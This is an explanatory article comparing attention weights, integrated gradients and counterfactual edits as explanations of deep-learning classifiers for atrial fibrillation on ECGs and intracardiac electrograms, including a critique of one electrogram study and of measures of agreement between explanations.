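# Whether attention weights, integrated gradients and counterfactual edits agree when they explain the same clinical deep-learning model

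## Three ways to explain a heart-signal classifier

An explanation method connects one prediction of a clinical machine-learning model to the parts of the patient data behind it. Three common methods are attention weights, integrated gradients (IG) and counterfactual edits. Attention weights are numbers that some models compute while making a prediction. IG divides the prediction among the input values. A counterfactual edit changes the input to see whether the prediction changes too. Researchers have applied two or all three of these methods to the same model of heart signals or hospital records, and the results often highlight different parts of the data. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with only one of these methods therefore cannot know what the others would have highlighted.

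### The signal and the classifier

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence of marks on the trace. The P wave comes first, as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall and narrow spike, follows when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave appears as the ventricles recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and shows how long the impulse takes to reach the ventricles. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally close to flat, and a raised or lowered one can be a sign of a heart attack. The RR interval is the time from one R peak (the peak of the QRS complex) to the next, and it shows whether the rhythm is regular. A standard recording has 12 leads, each a view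 of the same beats from a different angle.

An electrogram records the heart's activity from the inside, through electrodes on a catheter. Doctors collect electrograms during ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an abnormal rhythm. *Interpretation of Intracardiac Electrograms Through Textual Representations* (Han, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) favours electrograms for studies of explanation because the signal is so local, with different rhythm disorders leaving distinct patterns at particular places in the heart.

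They studied atrial fibrillation (AF), which is also the most useful example here. In AF the atria beat chaotically and out of step with the ventricles, which raises the risk of stroke and heart failure. Han and colleagues estimate that AF has affected more than 60 million people over the past thirty years. The two main signs of AF on an ECG are a weak or missing P wave and irregular RR intervals.

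A classifier for AF is a function $F$ that takes in a signal $x$ and returns a probability. Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, trained an AF classifier on 10-second recordings with 12 leads and 250 samples a second, so each input contains 30,000 numbers. The function has too many parameters for anyone to work out its reasoning by reading them. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, add that some models now predict things from an ECG that experts find hard or impossible to see, such as age, anaemia or diabetes, so a cardiologist cannot check these predictions by looking at the trace.

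### Attention weights

Attention weights come from the transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each with its own vector of numbers. In text a token is a word or part of a word. In a heart signal it can be a single sample or a short stretch of the trace. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes three new vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, and the softmax function turns the results into weights:

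$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. For each $i$, the weights are positive and sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. A weight therefore measures how much the layer draws on a position. A stretch of signal that lowers the probability of AF can get as large a weight as one that raises it, because the direction of the effect depends on the value vector and on later layers.

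Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layers are stacked, and each takes the output of the one below as its input. The encoder of the first transformer, the part that processes the input, had six layers of eight heads, which gives 48 tables of weights for a single input. Producing one heatmap requires merging these tables, which Han and colleagues did by averaging over all heads and layers.

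Only the first layer's attention weights apply directly to the input tokens. Later layers apply theirs to internal vectors that already mix information from many positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each internal vector in BERT, a 12-layer language model, came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A model of heart signals may mix information more or less than BERT does, but it uses the same mechanism. A large weight on a P wave in the tenth layer therefore applies to a vector stored at the P wave's position, and most of that vector's content may come from elsewhere in the trace.

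Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention partly address the weaknesses of raw attention weights as explanations. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to trace them back to the input tokens. Rollout scores correlated better than raw attention with the effect of removing tokens. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight before combining the layers, so weights with little influence on the prediction count for little. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included gradient-weighted attention in a benchmark on hospital records.

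Different weights can also give exactly the same output. If there are more positions than the value vectors have dimensions, some value vectors are combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the sum. Brunner and colleagues proved that with $n$ positions and value vectors of length $d_v$, the weights for each query can vary in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions while the output stays the same. For a head with value vectors of length 64, as in BERT, attending to all 1,000 samples of a one-second electrogram would leave at least 935 such directions. The proof treats the weights as free to vary, but a real model computes them from queries and keys, so it may not be able to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this and reports that the result then depends heavily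 on the length of the key vectors.

### Integrated gradients

IG starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. The gradient is a poor guide to an input's importance once the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a score based on that gradient alone gives $x$ no credit, although only $x$ could have raised the output. Similarly, when a classifier's output for AF is already near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for the inputs that raised it.

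IG avoids this by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a flat line, and runs straight to the actual input $x$. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient of $F$ with respect to input value $i$ at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. The score for that value is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

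In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path and takes the average. In the one-variable case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

The scores always add up like this. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is the sum, over all input values, of the gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives

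$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) works through the same derivation for an ECG, where each score belongs to one lead at one moment. If a classifier returns a probability of 0.03 for the baseline and 0.93 for the patient, the scores across all leads and moments sum to 0.90. A positive score means the value raised the probability relative to the baseline, and a negative score means the value lowered it. The scores form an attribution map when laid over the trace. They depend on the baseline, which is usually a flat line. A living heart doesn't produce a flat line, so Getnet and colleagues use a resting ECG instead.

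### Counterfactual edits

In a counterfactual edit, the researcher changes the input signal $x$ to $x^*$, runs the classifier again and compares the new probability $F(x^*)$ with the original $F(x)$. The explanation is the difference between $x$ and $x^*$, and how much it explains depends on how the edit was produced.

Some researchers choose the edit by hand. Han and colleagues smoothed their electrograms with a moving average because they reasoned that sharp oscillations hold most of the information that separates AF from a normal heartbeat. In other edits, they appended extra tokens as noise or flipped the AF label. Each edit tests one suspicion, so if the probability doesn't change, the classifier may still depend on something the researchers didn't think to edit.

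A search can instead look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that first proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning, sets this up as a search for the $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(F(x^*) - y^*)^2 + d(x, x^*)$$

where $y^*$ is the target probability and $d$ measures the distance between the original input and the edited one. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that scores diabetes risk from eight measurements, with a target score of 0.5. For one woman the answer was that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a score of 0.51. The choice of $d$ shapes the answer. A sum of absolute differences tends to change a few values and leave the rest alone, while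 a sum of squared differences spreads small changes over many values.

A heart signal has thousands of inputs, compared with eight in that example. With so many inputs, the smallest change that alters the classifier's output can be a faint pattern of noise that no patient's heart would produce. Computer-vision researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, and the 2017 paper treats them as a reason for caution because the edited input has to be possible as well as close to the original. A later review, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), recommends making small changes to few features, with a result that lies near the training data and keeps the correlations found there.

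One way to make the edits realistic is to use a generative model, which learns to produce realistic signals. Jang and Jo used one on an ECG that their classifier had scored as almost certainly free of AF. The edit raised the AF probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712, and the new trace had weaker P waves and irregular RR intervals, as a cardiologist would expect. It also varied more from peak to peak, which Jang and Jo do not attribute directly to AF. Because several features changed at once, a reader cannot tell from the two traces alone which features raised the probability. According to *UniCoMTE* (2025), which presents another counterfactual method for ECG classifiers, generative approaches may also be hard to apply to other diagnoses and models. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes a method that combines search with real data. It retrieves a stored example, aligns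 its R peaks with the patient's, and then reduces the number of changes.

### An example with two findings

Attention gives unsigned weights, IG gives signed scores, and an edit gives a second signal with its own probability. A toy classifier is enough to show how far apart these can be for one patient. Let $a$ be 1 if the P wave is missing and 0 if it is there. Let $b$ be 1 if the rhythm is irregular and 0 if it is regular. The classifier is

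$$F(a, b) = a + b - ab$$

The model $F$ returns 0 when neither finding is present and 1 when at least one is. The patient has both, so the input is $(1, 1)$ and $F = 1$. The baseline is $(0, 0)$.

IG averages the gradient along the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline to the patient. On this path, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 1 - \alpha$, which averages 0.5. The same is true for $b$, so IG gives each finding 0.5, and the two scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. The plain gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero for both findings, so a map of it would be blank.

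For the counterfactual edits, restoring the patient's P wave gives $F(0, 1) = 1$, and making the rhythm regular gives $F(1, 0) = 1$. Neither edit alone changes the output, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the classifier ignores both findings. Making both edits together lowers $F$ to 0. A search for the smallest edit that lowers $F$ to 0.5 would also have to change both findings.

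Attention needs a network with internal layers, so suppose that earlier layers have combined the findings and that two tokens each hold the value $F$. The last layer returns $w_1 F + w_2 F$, which equals $F$ for any weights that sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. But if the first token is at the P wave and the second is between two beats, the heatmap highlights the P wave with the first pair of weights and the rhythm with the second.

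All of these answers are correct, but they need not match, because each method measures something different. Integrated gradients divides the rise in the model's output from the baseline among the findings. The gradient shows how the output would respond to a slight change in this patient's findings, an edit shows how it changes when a particular finding is removed, and attention shows how much one layer drew on each position.

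The reader also cannot work out the other answers from one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product of two inputs as its example. If $a$ and $b$ are the findings above, $ab$ is 1 only when both are present. IG again gives each finding 0.5, but now undoing either one alone changes the output from 1 to 0.

Several other attribution methods are common in work on clinical models. The table gives definitions based on Wagner and colleagues, Sarpong and Commey, and Fan and colleagues, and shows each method applied to the patient with both findings. Methods that need a baseline again use $(0, 0)$.

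| Method | How it scores an input value | Scores for $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Size of the gradient at the input | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the input value | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average size of the gradient over many noisy copies of the input | About 0.08 each, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Sum of the activations in a convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | None, because $F$ has no such layer |
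| SHAP | Average change in the output when the value joins the others, over every order of joining (the Shapley value) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME | Coefficient in a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near the input | Between 0 and 0.5 each, depending on how much distant copies count |

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers can measure how closely two explanations agree, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can be right. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. A heatmap that highlights the place where the P wave should be is plausible to a cardiologist looking for AF, but it is faithful only if the classifier used that part of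 the signal. If the classifier had instead relied on electrical noise from one hospital's machines, a faithful heatmap would highlight the noise, and the cardiologist would probably think the heatmap was faulty.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reasons, so they can only rate whether the explanation is plausible. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking heatmaps accompany the correct predictions, yet none of the heatmaps would reflect how the model reasons. They also advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with answers that humans supply. An explanation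 method has to work for wrong predictions too, and a faithful account of a wrong diagnosis may look nothing like a cardiologist's reasoning.

Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model, commonly by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. This can mislead, as in the toy classifier, where removing one finding leaves $F$ at 1. The test would count against IG even though IG's scores are correct for what it measures. The test can also mislead because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, an input with parts altered or removed may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output can fall for that reason alone. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful on every input, because explanations are approximations and lose information. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for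 a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

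## An atrial fibrillation model explained by all three methods

In their electrogram study, Han and colleagues applied attention maps, IG and counterfactual edits to an AF classifier. Earlier work on electrograms had offered only one kind of explanation, such as a Grad-CAM heatmap, and they warn that a single kind can mislead. They present the three together as a "multi-perspective" view of the model that could help clinicians. IG and one of the edits suggest that the classifier depends on the sharp oscillations in the signal, while attention highlights the two ends of the recording. But the three analyses differ in other ways besides the method, so the study only partly answers whether the methods agree.

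### Electrograms as text

The recordings come from the left atria of two patients at a hospital in Pittsburgh, one with a normal heartbeat and one with AF. A catheter with 48 electrodes took 1,000 samples a second, at 20 positions in the healthy patient and 45 in the patient with AF. Han and colleagues cut each electrode's recording into one-second pieces, producing 27,840 normal signals and 64,800 AF signals.

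They then turned each piece into a sequence of 1,000 tokens. A program rescales the signal to run from 0 to 1, multiplies every sample by 250 and rounds down. A sample 55% of the way up the range gets level 137 and becomes the token "signal_137". The rescaling discards the absolute voltage, so the model works only with the shape of each signal. Accuracy rose from 64.4% with 50 levels to 75.4% with 200 and 99.2% with 250.

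The tokens go into BigBird, a transformer for long texts that Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues introduced in *Big Bird* (2020). BigBird had already learned to fill in missing words in books, news and Wikipedia, and Han and colleagues then trained it further (finetuned it) on electrograms. With the same fill-in task on electrograms, the model reached 96.7% accuracy with the earlier text training and 63.6% without it.

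During finetuning, a mask token replaces a random 75% of the signal tokens, and the model has to predict the originals. Masking this many makes it harder to guess a sample from its neighbours. One more token follows the signal and stands for either AF or a normal heartbeat. This token is always masked, and the model classifies the signal by predicting it.

The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

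$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log P(t_i \mid T) \;-\; \log P(\text{correct label} \mid T)$$

Here $T$ is the masked sequence, $M$ is the set of masked positions and $t_i$ is the original token at position $i$. The label is one of the masked tokens, so the sum already includes it, but only as one term among about 751. The second part gives the label extra weight, which raised accuracy from 96.7% to 99.2% but also raised the mean squared error of the filled-in signal from 0.44 to 0.80. Training on the label alone gave 63.0% accuracy.

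A score of 63% is probably no better than always giving the same answer. One version of LongFormer, another transformer in the study, had a sensitivity of 69.0%, a specificity of 98.4% and an accuracy of 87.7%. These figures imply that about 36% of the test signals belong to one class and 64% to the other, so a model that always predicted the more common class would score about 64%.

The 99.2% has a more serious limit, because each class comes from one patient. Any test set with both classes must therefore contain signals from the same two people as the training set. The classifier may have learned to recognise AF, or it may have learned to distinguish these two hearts or these two recording sessions. Han and colleagues argue that the variety of catheter positions makes up for the small number of patients, but at every position each diagnosis still comes from only one patient.

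They also tested the models on a public set of recordings from the right atria of eight other patients. BigBird scored 80.3% without further training and 99.8% after finetuning on them. All eight patients were in AF or atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. If every recording has the AF label, a model that always predicts AF would score 100%. So these results can't show whether the classifier recognises a normal heartbeat in someone new.

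This weakens the inference from "the classifier uses the oscillations" to "it uses them as a cardiologist would". An explanation of the classifier could still be faithful, even if the model had learned to tell two patients apart.

### Attention at the two ends

BigBird's standard version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the averaged attention map combines 144 tables of weights. Average attention was highest at the start and end of the sequence. It oscillated slightly less after finetuning, but its overall distribution barely changed. It was also much the same whether the program masked only the label or the label and 75% of the signal. Han and colleagues conclude that the attention weights gave little insight into the model's decisions.

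They explain the pattern by suggesting that important information in ordinary text often comes at the beginning or the end, and that BigBird's attention to those positions carried over to electrograms. BigBird's design is another possible explanation. In an ordinary transformer every token can attend to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. BigBird reduces this by dividing the sequence into blocks, most of which attend only to their neighbours, some random blocks and a small number of "global" blocks that are connected to the whole sequence. If the global blocks are at the two ends, the design itself produces some extra attention there.

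The default settings make this likely. Hugging Face's *BigBird* documentation for the pretrained model that the study used lists blocks of 64 tokens, with a window of three blocks, three random blocks and two global blocks. The code in TensorFlow's *bigbird_attention.py* (2024) places the two global blocks first and last. An electrogram of 1,000 samples, plus the label and three marker tokens, makes 1,004 tokens, which are padded to 1,024, or 16 blocks. The sparse scheme applies at this length unless someone turns it off, because the software switches to full attention only when an input has 704 tokens or fewer, according to a warning message in the forum post *Attention type 'block_sparse' is not possible if sequence_length*.

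A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that BigBird has no preferences at all and every token spreads its attention evenly over the blocks open to it. Tokens in the first and last blocks attend to all 16 blocks. Those in the second and second-to-last attend to 7, and those in the other 12 blocks attend to 8. If the random blocks all fall in the middle, the share of attention that each end block receives is

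$$\frac{1}{16}\left(\frac{2}{16} + \frac{2}{7} + \frac{12}{8}\right) \approx 11.9\%$$

The 14 blocks in between receive about 5.4% each. Each end block would therefore get 2.2 times as much attention as a middle block before the model had learned anything from text or electrograms. This pattern would also persist after finetuning and a change of masking, as the observed pattern did.

This calculation assumes that the map averages over all attending tokens. The argument is weaker if Han and colleagues plotted only the attention from the label token. That token is in the last block, so it can attend to everything, and the block scheme alone would not concentrate its attention at the ends. The marker tokens at the start and end of the sequence might also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the block scheme.

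Three simple checks could distinguish these explanations. If the block scheme causes the peaks, the map should show two raised stretches, each 64 tokens wide. The same pretrained model can also run with full attention, and if the peaks at the ends then disappeared, the block scheme would be the cause. The copy without text training uses the same blocks, so peaks at both ends of its map could not come from patterns learned from text.

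Either way, a high weight on an end block does not mean that the first or last 64 milliseconds of the heartbeat matter most. Global blocks carry information between distant parts of a sequence, and Zaheer and colleagues found that random and neighbouring blocks alone were not enough to match BERT. After one layer, the vectors in the first block can contain information from the whole electrogram, including its oscillations. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, and the architecture here promotes it. The classifier may therefore use the oscillations even though the attention map does not highlight them.

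### Integrated gradients with and without a masked signal

For IG, the baseline was a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length. Padding represents the absence of a signal, whereas a flat line would still be a signal, with every token at the same level. The scores therefore measure what each token contributes compared with having nothing in its place. A value halfway between two token numbers has no meaning, so IG on text normally follows a path between the tokens' vectors, although the intermediate points correspond to no real token.

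Before finetuning, with only the label masked, the scores looked random. After finetuning, they peaked around the oscillations in the signal, which Han and colleagues regard as clinically sensible. The researchers also mapped the scores for eight randomly chosen signals. In the four normal signals, the scores clustered tightly around the fluctuations. In the four AF signals, they rose and fell with the irregular oscillations, though the researchers describe these more tentatively.

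The change in the IG map after finetuning counts in favour of IG. Before finetuning, the model had no experience of the label tokens, so it had learned nothing about AF that a map could explain. An explanation of what the classifier learned should therefore change with finetuning, and the IG map did. The attention map hardly changed, even though the model went from having learned nothing about electrograms to classifying them almost perfectly. Finetuning could have acted through the value vectors and other parts of the network that attention weights leave out, but in that case attention weights would not show what the model learned.

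The peaks disappeared when the program masked 75% of the signal as well as the label. The scores then spread evenly over the sequence, with some concentration at the start. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model uses the whole sequence for context. The masking itself is also a reason to expect this pattern, because about 750 of the 1,000 positions hold the same mask token. A mask at the peak of an oscillation differs from a mask on a flat stretch only in its position, so the scores there cannot reflect the shape of the signal underneath.

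The two maps therefore explain predictions from different inputs. Training and the regular test always hid three quarters of the signal, leaving the model about 250 samples. The sensible-looking map, with peaks at the oscillations, comes from masking only the label, which gives the model all 1,000 samples. The model may well classify these fuller signals correctly, but this map does not directly explain the predictions behind the 99.2%.

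The match with clinical expectations is also easy to overrate. Much of the difference between electrograms is in their oscillations, since flat stretches look similar in any heart. A classifier that had only learned to tell two patients apart would probably rely on the oscillations too.

### Smoothed signals, added tokens and flipped labels

Han and colleagues call their three edits token substitution (smoothing the signal), token addition (appending 250 noise tokens with a new set of names) and label flipping. They tested each edit on a model that had not been trained on it and on a model finetuned with it, and repeated the tests with a vision transformer that received the electrograms as images. The table gives the accuracies.

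| Edit | Text model, not finetuned on the edit | Text model, finetuned on the edit | Image model, not finetuned on the edit | Image model, finetuned on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 74.7% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Added tokens | 77.4% | 99.0% | 73.8% | 99.1% |
| Flipped labels | 91.3% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |

Smoothing is the edit that bears most directly on the IG map, because it removes the sharp oscillations that IG highlighted. The text model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 74.7%. How large an effect this is depends on how many of the test signals were smooth. The paper describes modifying a random 25% of each batch. If that means a quarter of the test signals, and the other three quarters kept their usual accuracy, the accuracy $a$ on the smoothed signals follows from

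$$0.75 \times 99.2 + 0.25\,a = 74.7$$

which gives $a \approx 1.2\%$. The classifier would have been wrong about almost every smoothed signal, far worse than guessing. Losing the evidence for AF could make it call AF signals normal, but it would also have to get nearly all the normal signals wrong. That could happen if the smoothed input was so strange that the model filled the blank with something other than a label.

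This result is inferred from the 25% share, but other numbers in the paper suggest that the share was larger. Each test batch contained a single signal, so it is unclear what a quarter of a batch would mean. The stronger evidence is the text model's mean squared error on the filled-in signals, which was 0.80 for unedited signals and 0.25 in the smoothing test. If three quarters of the signals in that test were unedited and kept their error of 0.80, the average would be 0.60 even if the model filled in every smoothed signal perfectly. An average of 0.25 would require at least 69% of the signals to be smoothed.

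If the share is between 69% and 100%, the accuracy on smoothed signals is between about 64% and 75%. A constant answer would score about 64%. That would mean smoothing removed most, perhaps all, of the classifier's advantage over a constant answer, which is more believable than an accuracy of 1.2%. This estimate assumes that the classifier performed as usual on the unedited signals in this test. The flipped-label test gives some support for that assumption, because it left the signals unchanged and its error was 0.81.

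Even a large drop may have occurred either because the classifier needed the oscillations or because smoothed electrograms looked unlike anything in its training. The other results in the table show that the oscillations are not the only difference between these two patients' signals. The image model kept an accuracy of 99.0% on smoothed signals without training on them, and the text model reached 96.3% after finetuning with them. The text model may still have relied on the oscillations before that finetuning. The study has no control edit that changes the signal just as much but keeps the oscillations. Including one would make the test fairer.

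The result with added tokens is harder to interpret. The model had never trained on the new token names, so their vectors were arbitrary to it. The extra 250 tokens also moved the label from about position 1,003 to position 1,253. According to Hugging Face, BigBird gives each absolute position its own representation, so the model had to predict the label at a position where it had never appeared during finetuning. Either change could account for the drop to 77.4%, so the drop doesn't show which part of the heartbeat the classifier uses.

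A counterfactual explanation requires a changed input, and flipping the label does not change the input. The signal stays the same and the label is always masked, so at test time the model gets the same input whether the hidden label is right or wrong. Accuracy should stay at 99.2% if the test compares predictions with the true labels, and fall to about 74.6% if it compares them with labels of which a quarter are false. The image model's 74.5% fits the second case. The text model's 91.3% fits neither, and would correspond to about 8% false labels. Whatever the reason for that figure, any drop in accuracy here comes from the labels used for scoring. Flipped labels can affect a model during finetuning, where they test how well it copes with mistakes in its training data.

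### How far the three results can be compared

Han and colleagues plot attention and IG as curves over the same signal but do not calculate a score for how closely the curves agree. Their published code has one script that draws attention maps and another that draws attribution scores. One curve visibly rises at the ends and the other at the oscillations, a difference large enough to trust without a score. Smaller differences, or differences between patients, would require one.

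The study also shows IG maps from the original model beside maps from three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), each finetuned on one of the edits. With only the label masked, IG scores looked random for the checkpoint finetuned on smoothing, still peaked at the oscillations for the one finetuned on added tokens, and peaked in arbitrary places for the one finetuned on flipped labels. Because these maps explain four different classifiers, they show how finetuning alters what IG highlights but cannot show whether IG and an edit agree about any one classifier.

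A model trained on smoothed signals should depend less on sharp oscillations, and this model's IG map no longer highlighted them. Its accuracy was 96.3%, so it presumably used other features. This is consistent with the original model's peaks reflecting something real about that model. Retraining several copies of each model would strengthen the evidence, since IG maps might also vary between training runs.

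For the original checkpoint, IG and smoothing both point to the oscillations, but attention does not. The agreement between IG and smoothing is loose because IG scores individual samples in one signal, whereas smoothing changes a whole signal at once and the paper reports its average effect over the test set. The two could match on average and still disagree about many individual heartbeats. The disagreement with attention is clearer, but BigBird's block structure may have caused much of it.

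A closer comparison would use the same checkpoint, signals and masking throughout. It could smooth only the stretches that IG ranks highest, then equally long stretches that IG ranks lowest, and measure which change lowers the probability of the correct label more. Repeating this with the stretches that attention ranks highest would compare all three methods under the same conditions. The original recordings are private, but the code and the recordings from the eight other patients are public. A test using those recordings would also need normal electrograms from other people.

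In their later paper *ECG-Byte*, Han, Duan and colleagues (2025) moved from electrograms to ordinary ECGs and from classifying signals to generating text about them. Their tokenizer merges common sequences of levels into longer tokens, and they map each token back to the trace to show which stretch it covers. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (2025) trained the same tokenizer on 300,000 ECGs to compare signals, images and symbols as inputs to a language model. *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the interest in symbols by pointing out that nobody can read the continuous vectors from a signal encoder or turn them back into a waveform. Readable tokens make it easier to check what went into a model. An explanation method is still needed to find out which tokens affected the prediction, and the choice of method matters as much as it did for the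 electrograms.

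## How agreement between explanations is measured

The electrogram study compared its attention and IG maps only by eye. A score allows finer comparisons, but the choice of score matters because the same two maps can agree perfectly on one score and not at all on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named conflicts between explanation methods the "disagreement problem" and proposed six scores for measuring them.

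### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The interviewees usually looked at the five to ten features with the largest scores, and 21 of them called this list the most critical information in an explanation. They said two explanations disagreed when the lists held different features. Many also saw disagreement when the order differed (18 people) or when a feature raised the prediction in one explanation and lowered it in the other (19 people). Sixteen compared the importance of particular pairs of features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

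All but one of the 25 participants said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. Krishna and colleagues therefore built their measures from the ranks and signs of the scores and ignored their size.

### The measures, with one heartbeat as an example

Take two explanations $A$ and $B$ of one prediction. A feature $s$ can be a column in a table, a word or a segment of an ECG. Let $r_A(s)$ be its rank in $A$ by absolute score, with 1 for the largest, and let $\sigma_A(s)$ be the sign of its score. Let $S$ be the set of features that are in the top $k$ of both explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the explanations have in common:

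$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|S|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in S : r_A(s) = r_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires both:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in S : \sigma_A(s) = \sigma_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in S : r_A(s) = r_B(s),\ \sigma_A(s) = \sigma_B(s)\}|}{k}$$

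Rank correlation uses all $n$ features, or any subset that the user chooses. It is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_s (r_A(s) - r_B(s))^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The sixth measure, pairwise rank agreement, is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

One heartbeat on an ECG can be divided into six segments that don't overlap: the P wave, the PR segment (the short flat stretch before the QRS complex), the QRS complex, the ST segment, the T wave and the TP segment (the rest period before the next P wave). In a hypothetical example, attention and IG rank these segments as follows, and a counterfactual edit changes only two of them.

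| Segment | Rank by attention | Rank by IG | Squared difference | Changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| QRS | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| T | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| ST | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| PR | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| TP | 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Attention and IG have the same top three segments, so their top-3 feature agreement is 1. None of those segments has the same rank in both, so their top-3 rank agreement is 0. The squared rank differences sum to 6, which gives $\rho = 1 - 36/210 \approx 0.83$. Of the 15 pairs of segments, 13 are in the same order in both rankings, so the pairwise rank agreement is 0.87.

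Each of these numbers should be compared with chance. For two random rankings of $n$ features, the average feature agreement is $k/n$, which is 0.5 for the top three of six, and the average rank agreement is $1/n$, or 0.17 here. Random rankings share all three top segments only 5% of the time and reach a correlation of 0.83 or more about 3% of the time, but their top-3 rank agreement is 0 in 59% of cases. In this example, the high scores are therefore stronger evidence that the explanations are similar than the rank agreement of 0 is that they conflict.

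The counterfactual edit changes two segments without ranking them, so it is fairest to compare them with the top two segments in each map. The top two for integrated gradients are QRS and T, and the edit changed neither, so the score is 0. The top two for attention are P and QRS, and the edit changed only P, so the score is 0.5. Two pairs chosen at random from the six segments have nothing in common 40% of the time, so a score of 0 on one heartbeat means little unless it recurs over many patients.

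### How far six methods agreed

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works by sampling), the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and IG. All six are attribution methods, so the study did not test attention weights or counterfactual edits. It did not use clinical data either. The two tabular data sets were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The others were news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

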